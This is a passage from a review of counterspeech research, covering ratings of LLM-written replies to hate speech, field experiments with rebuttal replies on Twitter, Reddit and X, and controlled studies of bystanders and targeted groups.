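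On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 2,444 workers saw only the comment and the reply. Another 2,353 also saw the forum's name, the previous message and a summary of the user. They used a five-point scale to rate whether the reply was relevant, suitable as counterspeech, truthful and probably written by AI. They also rated whether it would persuade the comment's author to rejoin the conversation civilly, and whether it would make the whole conversation more civil.

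In the first group, the version prompted with both the conversation and the user's past comments beat the generic one on suitability and on persuading the author. In the second group, the version prompted with only the conversation was significantly better than the generic one at persuading the author. It is therefore uncertain whether knowing a user's history helps.

All four versions with a fine-tuned model did worse than the generic one on every quality except sounding human. Many of their replies read like ordinary forum chat, such as "I think it's more about the color than anything else." In the worst of the four, 91% of replies contained no request to the author, no appeal to a norm and no opening instruction. This measure suits a moderator better than other counterspeakers, because a factual rebuttal such as "Immigrants who work here pay tax on their wages, same as you" would also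 fail it. But the workers gave lower suitability ratings to replies that failed it.

The real gap was probably wider than the ratings suggest. Between 3% and 13% of the replies from each fine-tuned version were toxic, but raters saw none of these because only typical replies were chosen for rating.

The automatic measures ranked the two versions that people liked best among the lowest of the 36, so a developer relying on these measures would have discarded both. Cima and colleagues compared the rankings of the seven tested versions with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other. The two groups of workers agreed fairly well with each other (0.62). The ROUGE-based ranking correlated at −0.05 with the first group's ranking and −0.43 with the second's, and the BERTScore-based ranking correlated at −0.71 with the second's.

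The workers agreed about individual replies only about as much as chance would predict (Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.004). Each reply received about 240 ratings per group, which was enough to compare the average quality of the versions, but one worker's rating did not reliably predict the others'. The comments were mostly obscene or insulting, so the results may not apply to hate speech against a group.

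### Correcting facts, challenging stereotypes, or both

Some hateful posts also contain a false claim. One post, for example, accuses Canada of making it illegal to protest against "LGBTQ stuff". A fact-checker could explain that the bill in question covered only intimidation near certain properties in one province. An NGO worker might instead address the post's underlying resentment toward gay and transgender people.

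In *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation*, Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini (2026) compared these approaches on 108 such posts, which they wrote from real fact-checking articles. GPT-4o mini answered each post three times, once in the style of a fact-checker using a fact-checking article, once in the style of an NGO using material from NGO reports, and once in a mixed style using both sources. Eleven fact-checkers and 12 NGO workers then edited the 324 replies.

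The drafts may not have saved the experts time. The experts left about 40% of the replies unchanged, but spent an average of eight minutes on each, about as long as NGO staff had needed to write a reply from scratch for CONAN. The comparison isn't exact, because the experts also had to check each reply against its sources and mark the passages that supported it.

Six volunteers compared heavily edited drafts with their edited versions. They preferred the edited version about two thirds of the time for following the guidelines, giving fuller information and sounding natural. On naturalness, however, two volunteers who judged the same pair agreed no more often than by chance.

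To compare the approaches, the team recruited 37 people through Prolific, a paid survey site, to rate the edited replies on four questions. The five possible answers ranged from "No attempt made" to "Very good". The table shows the average ratings, where higher is better.

| Style of reply | Challenging the facts | Challenging the stereotype | Discouraging agreement with the post | Promoting empathy |
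|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 3.37 | 2.57 | 2.88 | 1.96 |
| NGOs | 2.43 | 2.94 | 2.71 | 2.96 |
| Mixed | 3.46 | 3.22 | 3.13 | 2.91 |

On the first, second and fourth questions, the mixed replies did about as well as the better of the other two styles and significantly better than the worse one. On discouraging agreement, they did significantly better than the NGO replies. The paper's conclusion instead claims a significant advantage over the fact-checkers' replies on this question, but its table gives a significance test only for the comparison with the NGO replies.

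The design partly guaranteed this result, because the instructions required mixed replies to address both the facts and the stereotype, while the other two styles had source material for only one. The question about discouraging agreement is the most informative, since none of the three sets of instructions mentioned it.

In a pilot with five people, volunteers concluded that a claim was true when an NGO-style reply did not dispute the facts. The team then told the paid readers in the final survey that every post contained misinformation, so the survey could not measure this risk. Bystanders on a real platform get no such notice and might make the same mistake as the volunteers, which would make the NGO replies less effective than the ratings suggest.

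### Replies that target the stereotype

*Deconstructing Stereotypes* (Damo, Urios Alacreu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model writes better replies if its prompt describes the stereotype behind a post. Annotators labelled about 500 hateful messages in English, with translations into Spanish and Italian. They marked whether the stereotype is explicit, whether it is about every member of a group, most of them or their supposed nature, and what kind of trait it attributes to them. For "Immigrants are thieves who live off the rest of us", the trait labels would probably be "moral or criminal threat" and "economic drain".

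The team generated replies from four kinds of prompt. One contained only the hateful message, and the others added a short statement of the implied stereotype, the labels, or both. Three native speakers of each language then rated four replies to each of 25 messages. All the replies came from Ministral, the model that had done best on the automatic measures and with the LLM judges. The raters also chose their favourite reply to each message, which gives 75 votes per language.

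| Information in the prompt | English | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message only | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Message and implied stereotype | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Message and labels | 25 | 31 | 15 |
| Message, implied stereotype and labels | 42 | 33 | 58 |

Prompts with labels did much better than those without in all three languages. With both the label and the implied stereotype added, the average rating for likely effectiveness rose from 3.37 to 4.40 out of 5 in English, from 3.08 to 4.21 in Spanish and from 3.45 to 4.67 in Italian. Adding only the implied stereotype hardly helped, and it slightly lowered the rating in English and Italian.

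People wrote the labels and corrected the statements. A live system would need software to do both and would probably make more mistakes. The labels can also end up in the reply. In one published example, the post insults women who want an abortion, and the reply denies that they are "criminals", although the post never calls them that. The word seems to come from the label for the trait, and introducing a new accusation is a poor way to defend anyone.

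For "factuality," raters scored how many specific facts a reply contained, not whether they were true. A reply with four invented facts could therefore score higher than one with a single true fact.

BERTScore gave Ministral's replies slightly lower scores when the prompt included the labels and the implied stereotype, although people clearly preferred those replies. Three LLM judges, including Ministral itself, agreed with people about which prompts were better, but their scores differed less between prompts. In English, the judges' overall score rose from 4.56 to 4.88, while the human score rose from 3.89 to 4.63.

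### What paid readers can tell

Paid readers can judge whether a reply is clear, polite and relevant to the post, and people with the right sources can check its facts. If most readers find a reply rude or off-topic, there is little reason to test it on a live platform.

Persuasiveness is harder to judge, because a reader can only guess how someone else will react. Cima and colleagues call their measure "perceived persuasiveness" and warn that it is not evidence of a change in attitude or behaviour. Their workers, like the annotators who preferred FIRE's replies, did not write the toxic comments, had no reputation to defend in the forum and could not answer back. Cima and colleagues also cite a field experiment in which replies that an LLM had adapted to the post led to more toxicity, although such replies might have looked good to a rater.

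Paid readers also have to read the whole reply, which may favour long ones. In the study by Cima and colleagues, the three versions without fine-tuning averaged 56 to 74 tokens (words or parts of words), while the four that people rated worse averaged 12 to 19. Length may not explain the difference in ratings, and annotators in the study by Zubiaga and colleagues preferred shorter replies. But people scrolling through comments can stop after the first sentence, so a long reply that is rated highly in a survey may have few readers on a platform.

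### Who should rate replies

Dinkar and colleagues found that researchers often judge replies themselves or ask other academics to. Academics are easy to recruit and understand the task, but researchers may favour their own system if they can tell which replies it wrote. Damo and colleagues used young raters with backgrounds in computer science, data science and communication, who may read a reply very differently from an older person with no interest in technology. In the much larger study by Cima and colleagues, older workers tended to rate replies as less persuasive.

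Crowdworkers are far more numerous and more varied, but they need clear instructions. Martone and colleagues screened out 30 people who failed a test of whether they understood the questions, and excluded four surveys because the respondents used only one or two of the possible answers.

Experts know the guidelines and can spot errors, but their judgments differ by profession. In the study by Martone and colleagues, NGO workers changed 68% of the mixed drafts they saw, and fact-checkers changed 44%. NGO workers usually deleted the stock phrase "it's important to recognize", while fact-checkers more often left it in. One editor removed a sentence about immigrants' contributions to society because it broke the fact-checkers' rules on neutral language, although an NGO worker might have considered it the most important part.

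Raters agree much more easily on narrow questions, such as whether a reply denounces a post, than on whether the denunciation would work. Zheng and colleagues asked two PhD students who work on hate speech detection to decide whether replies used strategies such as facts or empathy. After discussing some examples, the students agreed closely (a kappa between 0.73 and 0.90).

Bonaldi and colleagues recommend a varied group of raters, including people who identify with a reply's likely readers, such as perpetrators and bystanders. None of the three rating studies from 2026 reports choosing raters because they belonged to an attacked group, although members of that group are the best judges of whether a reply supports them or speaks over them. Mathew and colleagues found that comments denouncing hate or warning of consequences received more likes than other kinds under videos attacking Black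 people, while other strategies received more likes under videos attacking other groups. The likes didn't necessarily come from members of those groups, but the pattern suggests that one panel of raters can't choose the best reply for everybody.

Recruiting people from the attacked group also means asking them to read hateful posts about themselves. Damo and colleagues used only volunteers and told them about the risks beforehand. A team could reduce the burden by having fact-checkers and other readers first remove false, rude or irrelevant replies, so that members of the group read only the rest.

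## Experiments and observation on live platforms

Paid readers can only guess how a hateful user would react to a reply, so researchers have replied to people who had just posted hate speech or abuse, mostly on Twitter, and tracked what those people did next. Others have studied conversations in which ordinary users answered hate on their own. In the literature review *Counterspeech*, Buerger (2024) notes that some platform executives have promoted counterspeech, without citing any evidence, as a way to reduce hate. The experiments give this claim limited support. Most found a small improvement, but their results differ on which replies produce it.

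### What a field experiment measures

Suppose a researcher replies to 100 hateful tweets and ten users delete theirs. Some might have done so anyway. To estimate how many, a field experiment randomly assigns hateful users either to receive a reply or to a control group that receives none. The two groups should then be alike on average, and a news event or a change in the platform's rules should affect both equally. Any later difference comes from the reply or from luck. The p-value is the probability that luck alone would produce a difference at least as large, and researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

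Some users delete their tweet after the researchers have assigned them to a group but before the reply arrives. If the researchers dropped these users from the reply group only, they would remove people who quickly regret their tweets from one group and keep them in the other. Intention-to-treat analysis avoids this by counting everyone in their randomly assigned group, whether or not they received the reply. This slightly understates the effect of receiving the reply but keeps the groups comparable.

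Researchers often express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely users differ from one another:

effect size = (average with replies − average without replies) / standard deviation

For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a user deleted a tweet, the standard deviation depends on p, here the share of users who did:

standard deviation = √(p × (1 − p))

If 20% of users delete their tweets, the standard deviation is 0.4, so an increase of 4 percentage points is an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. If only 5% do, the same increase is an effect of about 0.18. Two experiments can therefore have similar effect sizes even if they lead to very different numbers of deleted tweets.

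### Who delivers the rebuke

Munger (2016), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, tested whether the effect of a rebuke depends on who sends it. In 2015, Munger searched Twitter for people who had directed an anti-black slur at another user. He excluded people who seemed to be joking with friends and those whose tweets were not regularly offensive, leaving 242 users, all white men or anonymous.

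People in the four reply groups received the same message, which reminded them that "there are real people who are hurt when you harass them". Munger controlled the accounts that sent it. Their cartoon profile pictures showed the same man with either light or dark skin, and each account had either no more than ten followers or about 500 followers that Munger had bought.

Only the message from a white account with many followers had a significant effect. Over the first week, its recipients' daily use of the slur fell by 0.26 more than the control group's. The average reduction was 0.16 over two weeks and 0.11 over a month, so it was probably only about 0.07 in the second half of the month. The effect was no longer significant after two months. Munger estimates that the 50 recipients used the slur 186 fewer times in the month than they otherwise would have.

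Slur use rose in one group, users who showed their real name or photo and were rebuked by a black account with few followers. Over the first week, they used the slur 0.28 more times a day than the control group. Only 84 users showed their name or photo, and they were spread over five groups, so a few angry people could have produced this result. It is still unwelcome for members of an attacked group who are thinking of replying themselves.

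### Empathy, humour and warnings

In *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech in a social media field experiment* (2021), Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues varied the message but kept the sender the same. Between November 2020 and January 2021, they replied to English-speaking Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic tweets. They replied within 24 hours, from accounts that gave no hint of gender, ethnicity or nationality. The analysis covers 1,350 users.

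| Group | Reply | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | A reminder that such language hurts the people it attacks, for example African Americans | 259 |
| Warning of consequences | A reminder that the user's friends and family can see the tweet too | 269 |
| Humour | A picture of an animal, with a caption telling the user to stop tweeting | 284 |
| Control | None | 538 |

Users in the empathy group were 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the original tweet (0.21 SD). Over the next four weeks, they posted 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets on average (0.10 SD). Humour and warnings had no consistent effect.

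The second figure looks much bigger in the Immigration Policy Lab's *Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech*, the team's summary for a general audience, which puts the reduction at about one third. Both descriptions can be right, because an effect can be large compared with the average number of tweets per user but small compared with the differences between users. If 1.3 tweets is a third, users in the control group posted an average of about four xenophobic tweets each, and if it is also 0.10 SD, the standard deviation is about 13. A standard deviation so far above the average means that a few users posted a great many xenophobic tweets while most posted hardly any.

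The evidence that users posted less hate is weaker than the evidence that they deleted more tweets. Hangartner and colleagues tested six outcomes, which raises the chance that at least one looks significant by luck. After a correction for this, p was 0.053 for deletions and 0.112 for the number of xenophobic tweets. They had also not planned to analyse that number separately. Their planned measure, xenophobic tweets as a share of all the user's tweets, did not change significantly. Users in the empathy group posted about 92 fewer tweets in total, so they may have become less active without becoming less hateful.

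A larger follow-up, *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025), compared three ways of evoking empathy. One message asked the user to imagine reading the tweet as a member of the group it attacked. Another asked the user to think of the last time somebody had attacked them on Twitter and compare the two experiences. The third described a friend or colleague from the group who had been hurt by such tweets. A fourth message only expressed disapproval. The researchers sent these messages as replies to Twitter users in the United States between November 2021 and January 2022, and analysed 2,102 of those users.

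In the control group, 5.1% of users deleted their tweet, compared with 8.7% of those who received any of the three empathy messages. This effect, 0.14 SD, remained significant after correction (p = 0.012). The empathy message that drew a comparison with the user's own experience did slightly better than the other two, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Of users who received only disapproval, 6.6% deleted their tweet, which was not significantly more than in the control group.

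Over the next four weeks, xenophobic tweets made up 0.6% of the control group's tweets and 0.3% in both the empathy and the disapproval groups, but neither reduction was significant. The two experiments support the claim that empathy leads a few more people to take back a tweet, but neither shows convincingly that empathy changes what they write afterwards.

Gennaro and colleagues also examined bystanders. Over the four weeks, tweets in the control group gained an average of 1.98 likes, while tweets that had received an empathy message gained 0.91. The difference was significant before correction (p = 0.040) but not after it (p = 0.080). The team counted deleted tweets as having no likes, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it, since only a few more users deleted their tweets after an empathy message. Fewer likes may also matter to perpetrators, because likes reward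 them for the post.

Very few perpetrators apologised. Of the 418 answers the accounts received, 13 were apologetic, 180 repeated the hate or attacked the account, and 225 were neutral. Benesch and colleagues consider an apology a sign of successful counterspeech, and by that standard nearly every message the accounts sent failed.

### A bot on Reddit

*Artificial intelligence against hate* (Bilewicz, Tempska and colleagues, 2021) describes a bot that automated both detection and reply. For about six months, the bot monitored two Reddit forums, r/MensRights and r/TooAfraidToAsk, and answered personal attacks, which were not necessarily hate speech. It built its messages from prepared phrases and posed as a man. To make it look human, the researchers bought an account with a history, posted ordinary comments from it on topics such as octopuses and jazz albums, and delayed each reply by three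 to six minutes.

The control group consisted of 437 users of other forums. The table shows personal attacks per 1,000 comments in the 60 days before and after the reply or, for the control group, a random moment.

| Message | Users | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people disapprove of such language | 208 | 23 | 17 |
| Respect is a virtue or makes discussion better | 141 | 21 | 14 |
| The person under attack has feelings | 105 | 25 | 20 |
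| No reply | 437 | 19 | 20 |

Attacks fell significantly after each kind of message, and the differences between the three were not significant. Empathy had the smallest effect.

Several features of the design make this result less certain than the table suggests. Users were not randomly assigned to receive replies, so the groups may have differed from the start, and those who received replies were already somewhat more aggressive. The bot also replied to people just after they had attacked somebody, when people are often at their worst and later calm down without help. The random moments used for the control group need not have followed an attack. Bilewicz and colleagues also included only users who posted at least as many comments after the reply as before, so the results leave out anyone who fell silent or left Reddit because of the reply.

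### Replies that language models wrote for each post

All these messages were generic, so the sender could use them under thousands of posts after reading only the name of the group. A language model can respond to what each post says almost as quickly.

In *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023) tested LLM-generated replies to hateful tweets about Ukrainian refugees on Polish Twitter. A classifier found the tweets, and GPT-4 wrote replies based on 23 articles from trusted sources. Human reviewers checked all 1,282 replies before posting and rejected 406, including 238 because the tweet wasn't hateful. The team posted 753 replies and left 729 similar tweets unanswered.

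Podolak and colleagues measured how many likes a hateful tweet gained for each view. Tweets that started a conversation and gained at least ten views averaged 0.027 likes per view if they received a reply and 0.035 if they did not, a reduction of 23% (p = 0.027). Among those with at least 100 views, the reduction was only 8% and not significant. There was no significant effect on hateful tweets that were replies to somebody else. The reduction was therefore significant in only one of four comparisons. The experiment did not measure whether the perpetrators changed.

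Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, compared generic replies with replies written for each post. They searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts with certain keywords in June and July 2024 and selected the hateful ones by hand. They then randomly assigned the users who wrote these posts to one of five groups. Two groups received a generic message that either appealed to empathy or warned of consequences. Two received a reply by the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which was instructed to use one of the same two strategies and refer to the content of the post in 30 to 40 words. The fifth group received no reply. The replies came from accounts that looked like those of ordinary users, and researchers checked the tone of the replies before posting them. The analysis covers 2,664 users.

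| Reply | Deleted the post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in toxicity of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Generic, empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| Generic, warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| Llama 3, empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Llama 3, warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

After Bär and colleagues adjusted for differences between users, such as how much hate they had posted before, only the generic warning had a significant benefit. It reduced hateful posts by about one per user over two weeks (p = 0.022). Users who received an empathetic reply from Llama 3 were 2.9 percentage points less likely to delete their post than users who received nothing (p = 0.035). The generic empathy message had almost the same effect (p = 0.055), so the problem may be empathy itself, at least on X in 2024, and not only the model.

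The model's tailored replies also did worse than generic ones. Users who received its warnings made 0.84 more hateful posts than users who received the generic warning (p = 0.032), and its empathetic replies led to more toxic language than the generic ones (p = 0.048). The word "backfire" in the title refers to these findings, but they don't show that the model's replies did worse than no reply. Users who received its warning posted almost exactly as much hate as users who received no reply, and the increase in toxicity after its empathetic replies was not significant compared with the control group. The only significant harm compared with no reply was the lower rate of deletion.

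Even these results are fragile. The main analysis contains 18 comparisons, so chance alone would produce about one with p below 0.05. Four met that threshold, with p between 0.022 and 0.048, but none would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that tailoring replies helps much, but weaker evidence that it does harm.

The finding conflicts with the ratings collected by Cima and colleagues, whose paid readers found some replies more persuasive when the model knew the context. Bär and colleagues suspect that users recognised that a machine had written the tailored replies and resented it, but they did not ask the users. Their published examples suggest another explanation. The model's warnings begin with a sentence about the post and then, much like a generic warning, tell its author that such language can damage "your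 personal and professional reputation". The tailored part is a short lecture on why the post is harmful, which users may have found more irritating than a blunt warning.

The team also examined users who pay for X Premium, whose posts the platform promotes. After an empathetic reply from Llama 3, these users posted significantly more hate than other users who received the same kind of reply. They may welcome arguments that bring them the wider audience they pay for.

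### A private conversation with a chatbot

Each of these replies was a single public message. In *Taming Toxic Talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried longer private conversations, like those that helped Megan Phelps-Roper leave the Westboro Baptist Church. They worked with the moderators of seven Reddit forums between August 2023 and April 2024. They invited people to talk to a chatbot, which ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, if moderators had removed one of their comments and software had also rated it as toxic. About 12% (893 people) agreed, and the researchers then randomly selected which of them the chatbot would message, so the control group had also agreed to talk.

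In the first round, the chatbot asked people why they had written the removed comment. Many became defensive or called it condescending. In the second round, it asked more generally about online behaviour, and the conversations went better.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the invitation | 20% | 9% |
| Conversations with hostility | 29% | 11% |
| Conversations with self-reflection | 12% | 34% |

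The second approach used a vaguer invitation, which fewer people accepted. Those who did were perhaps more patient, which may explain some of the approach's success. Some users thanked the chatbot or asked it for advice, and one described talking to it as cathartic.

Over the following four weeks, the people who had talked to the chatbot did not differ significantly from the control group in how toxic their comments were, how much they posted or how often moderators removed their comments. Those who had reflected on their behaviour did not improve more than those who had been hostile. Foote and colleagues found that people with a more toxic record were more likely to have hostile conversations, so the reflective ones may have seldom posted toxic comments before and had little to improve.

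This result shows that judging a reply by the answer it gets can be misleading. A researcher who had read only the conversations would have considered the second chatbot a success.

### Organised groups and ordinary conversations

Experiments have mostly tested a single message from one stranger. But organised counterspeech involves many people replying together for months. Researchers could not easily assign such a campaign to some conversations and withhold it from others, so they have observed these campaigns as they happened.

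Joshua Garland and colleagues studied about 180,000 political conversations on German Twitter over four years. A far-right group called Reconquista Germanica had coordinated hateful posts there, and in 2018 another group, Reconquista Internet, formed to answer them. The researchers trained classifiers on the two groups' tweets and used them to label the other tweets. Their results suggest that counterspeech, especially when organised, may help curb hate, but the researchers do not claim a causal effect.

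*Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* continues this work with more than 130,000 German Twitter discussions over four years, starting at the height of the refugee crisis in 2015. It compares kinds of reply by what followed them in the next tweet, in the rest of the discussion and over the following days. Plain opinions without insults were followed by the least hate, even if they contained no facts. Under "Immigrants are thieves who live off the rest of us", such a reply might be "I don't agree, and I'm glad they live here." Sarcasm could also help, particularly against organised extremists. The usual lists of strategies don't include plain opinions, although they are probably the easiest replies to write.

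*The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Countering Hate Speech on Reddit* (Lee, 2024) reports that in Reddit forums devoted to hate, polite counterspeech did little to reduce users' involvement, while hostile counterspeech did reduce it. This is weaker evidence against the common advice to avoid hostility than it seems, because users who leave a forum after an insult may move to another where people hold the same opinions.

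Julian Ernst and colleagues studied comments on German YouTube videos made to counter extremism and prejudice against Muslims. Many of the comments repeated the prejudice. The videos may have provoked these comments, or they may have attracted people who already held those views and would have written something similar elsewhere.

The #iamhere groups, which began in Sweden in 2016 as #jagärhär, work in the comment sections under news articles on Facebook. Members go to a comment section together, write calm comments and like one another's, so that Facebook shows these comments near the top. This can improve what bystanders read even if no perpetrator changes their behavior, but it also makes the effect hard to measure. If 20 of 100 comments are hateful and members add 100 calm ones, the share of hateful comments falls from 20% to 10%, although there are still 20 of them.

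### Why observation cannot settle the cause

People choose which posts to answer. Counterspeech will look effective if they mostly answer mild posts, whose authors were unlikely to cause more trouble, and harmful if they answer the worst ones. Causation can also run the other way, because more people may dare to speak up once a discussion has become less hateful.

Researchers try to reduce these problems by matching pairs of discussions that were similar until one received a certain kind of reply, and comparing what happened afterwards. Matching works only for features that the researchers have recorded. Two discussions might have the same topic and number of hateful tweets, but if the perpetrator in the one that received the reply was about to go to bed, the reply could appear to have stopped the hateful tweets.

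Outside events can also make observational results hard to interpret. A few months before the counterspeech group Reconquista Internet appeared, Germany began to enforce a law that required large platforms to remove clearly illegal posts quickly. A decline in hate speech in 2018 could therefore be due to the law, the counterspeakers, both, or a calmer news year. An experiment avoids this problem because such events would affect its treatment and control groups equally.

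*Echoes of Discord* (2025) follows Reddit conversations to see whether people who posted hate return after counterspeech and, if so, whether they post more hate or something harmless. It then trains models to predict their reaction. Observation suits prediction better than it suits causal claims, because predicting a reaction doesn't require knowing its cause. A counterspeaker could use the predictions to avoid replies that usually precede more hate, though changing the wording might not change the reaction.

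Carla Schieb and Mike Preuss simulated a Facebook discussion on a computer instead of observing a real one, which let them control everything in it. Counterspeakers considerably influenced the simulated audience, though how much depended on the size of the hateful group. Schieb and Preuss assumed, however, that comments can shift readers' opinions.

### Why the experiments disagree

All the experiments except the one by Bilewicz and colleagues used random assignment, which protects against these problems, but they reached different conclusions. The table lists the main result of each.

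| Experiment | Participants | Observed for | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munger | 242 Twitter users | Up to two months | Fewer slurs after a rebuke from a white account with many followers |
| Hangartner and colleagues | 1,350 Twitter users | Four weeks | More deletions after empathy |
| Bilewicz and colleagues | 891 Reddit users, not randomly assigned | 60 days | Fewer personal attacks after all three messages |
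| Gennaro and colleagues | 2,102 Twitter users | Four weeks | More deletions after empathy |
| Podolak and colleagues | 1,482 tweets in Polish | Six days to about a month | Fewer likes per view for some tweets |
| Bär and colleagues | 2,664 X users | Two weeks | Less hate after a generic warning, fewer deletions after tailored empathy |
| Foote and colleagues | 893 Reddit users | Four weeks | No significant change |

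The results conflict most on empathy. Empathetic messages increased deletions in 2020 and 2021 but seem to have reduced them in 2024, even though Bär and colleagues modelled their generic messages on those of Hangartner and colleagues. Bär and colleagues suggest that Twitter had changed. Elon Musk had bought it in 2022, and reports described it as more hostile and less strictly moderated, so users may have had less reason to fear the consequences of leaving a post up. No experiment has tested this explanation by running the same messages on two platforms at the same time.

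The recipients also differed. Hangartner and colleagues looked for attacks on immigrants and minorities. Bär and colleagues used keywords including "nazi" and "parasite", and one of their published examples is a post calling Joe Biden a Nazi. Appealing to the feelings of a minority makes little sense in reply to such a post. Llama 3 generated a reply calling the comparison disrespectful to the Nazis' victims, which is reasonable but unlikely to embarrass someone who is angry with a president.

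Strategies with the same name can also contain quite different messages. The warning that failed in 2020 told people that their friends and family could see the tweet. The generic warning that worked in 2024 also mentioned their reputation at work. A threat to someone's job may be more persuasive than the disapproval of family, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show this.

The outcomes also measure different things. Someone may delete a post to avoid embarrassment and go on posting hate, or leave it up and post less hate afterward. In the 2024 experiment, users who received tailored empathy were the least likely to delete their post, but they posted slightly fewer hateful posts than the control group. Later hateful posts are harder to count than deletions because software has to identify them. Gennaro and colleagues counted a tweet as xenophobic only if it contained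 a word from their list and Perspective API rated it as severely toxic, and found that such tweets made up less than 1% of the total. Bär and colleagues ran a classifier on up to 100 posts per user, and it flagged about nine. The classifier's mistakes probably affected all groups alike, but they would make a small effect harder to detect.

In Munger's 2015 experiment, the only effective account looked like a popular man of the same race as the people it rebuked. Most later experiments used accounts that revealed as little as possible about their owner, which makes messages easier to compare but may remove much of what persuades people. The experiments with public replies generally tried to make the sender look like an ordinary user, but Cima and colleagues recommend that anyone who deploys such a system disclose that an AI is involved. A labelled bot might do better or worse than the disguised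 ones.

Results depend on when a study measures them, because effects fade. Munger's effect was more than twice as strong after one week as after a month, and a study that reported only the second month would have found no effect. Most other experiments gave one figure for the whole period, so readers can't tell whether a small average reflects a lasting change or a few days of restraint.

Many accounts disappear during an experiment because the user deletes or hides them or the platform suspends them. Hangartner and colleagues lost 230 accounts, and Gennaro and colleagues lost 339, of which Twitter had suspended 253. Both teams left these accounts out of their main analyses. Munger instead assumed that people who had disappeared used no further slurs, reasoning that they were no longer harassing anyone in public.

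Leaving out users whose accounts disappear can mislead, and so can counting them as posting no hate. Suppose a reply makes the ten most hateful of 100 users so angry that they hide their accounts and carry on in private. If the researchers leave them out, the remaining 90 look less hateful than the control group, although nobody has improved. If the researchers count them as posting no hate, the reply looks even more effective. The teams therefore checked whether accounts disappeared more often after a reply. They found little sign of this, and Gennaro and colleagues got similar results when they put the missing users back with a fixed value. But even if equal numbers left each group, the kinds of people who left may have differed, and none of the experiments could follow users who opened a new account under another name.

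## Controlled experiments on bystanders, targets and beliefs

Researchers can see from a platform's data that someone deleted a post, but not what the author thought, whether a silent reader changed their mind, or how the people it attacked felt. To find out, they recruit volunteers, show them hateful posts, replies or arguments, and ask them questions. These experiments are less realistic because participants know they are in a study and read replies they might otherwise have scrolled past.

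### Bystanders who watch a bot reply

In *Echoes of Norms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested replies to hate speech on 52 Chinese people aged 18 to 27, most of them undergraduates. They chose people who were interested in subjects such as gender and race, opposed hate speech and usually kept quiet. They built an imitation of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, using real hateful posts from the site. Each participant picked eight questions from a list of 27. Under each question, they read a few neutral answers, a hateful one, and then a reply from "Civilbot", which was labelled as belonging to the platform. They could like the reply or write their own.

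GPT-5 generated the replies in eight versions, which combined three choices: a question or a statement, a positive or a negative tone, and an appeal to reason or to emotion. Every participant saw all eight.

On five-point scales, participants gave the bot 3.33 for credibility but only 2.84 for the strength of its reasons, and many called its arguments formulaic or irrelevant. Appeals to reason scored significantly higher than appeals to emotion, but only when the tone was positive. Some participants found it hollow for a bot to say "I stand with" a group, because a machine cannot do so. Empathetic messages did best in two of the Twitter experiments, but those messages came from accounts that looked human and were aimed at perpetrators.

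Participants' confidence in answering hate and their willingness to join in rose only slightly after they read the bot's reply. None of the three choices made a significant difference to these increases. The paper attributes both increases to positive tone, but its own test does not support that (p = 0.198). Every session included a reply, so it is unclear how much the answers would have changed if participants had simply answered the same questions twice.

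The interviews suggest why the average changed so little. Participants described four reactions, two of which would cancel out the other two.

| | More likely to join in | Less likely to join in |
|---|---|---|
| The bot's reply seemed good | They borrowed its arguments or felt safer commenting | They felt that the bot had dealt with the post, and at most liked its reply |
| The bot's reply seemed poor | They wanted to add what it had missed | They decided that the subject was too difficult for them |

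A platform that counted only new replies would miss people who were glad somebody had objected but saw no need to add anything. One participant explained, "I don't want to be the pioneer or opinion leader."

### A factual reply and the people under attack

Obermaier, Schmuck and Saleem (2021), in *I'll be there for you?*, cite earlier evidence that bystanders from outside the attacked group are less likely to step in once somebody else has. For their own experiment, on members of the attacked group, they recruited 362 Muslims in Germany in May 2020 and analysed the answers of 328, leaving out people who had rushed or had trouble understanding the questions.

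Participants saw a mock Facebook post in which a newspaper reported that several daycare centres had stopped serving pork. Below it, a user called Alex made either a fairly neutral remark or a hateful one that called Muslims parasites. In two of the four groups, someone replied to the hateful comment, either "Mark", who said he was not a Muslim, or "Malik", who said he was. Both replies called the accusations wrong and appealed to the values of an open society.

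The table compares the three groups that saw the hateful comment with the group that saw the neutral one. Both outcomes use five-point scales, and the second column shows the difference after accounting for how threatened and how responsible participants felt.

| What participants read | Feeling threatened as Muslims | Intention to insult non-Muslim Germans in return |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful comment alone | +0.91 | +0.29 |
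| Hateful comment and Mark's reply | +1.01 | −0.29 |
| Hateful comment and Malik's reply | +1.08 | −0.28 |

The replies did not make participants feel less threatened. They did reduce the intention to respond with insults, by 0.58 after Mark's reply and 0.57 after Malik's, compared with the hateful comment alone (p = 0.04 for each). The evidence is modest because both results only just reach significance. None of the three groups differed significantly from the neutral one in this intention, so the hateful comment alone had not clearly made people want to insult anyone.

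Participants were much more inclined to answer with facts (an average of 3.77) than with insults (2.39). The replies from Mark and Malik did not change participants' inclination to answer with facts, so there was no sign that members of the attacked group leave the arguing to others once somebody has spoken up for them.

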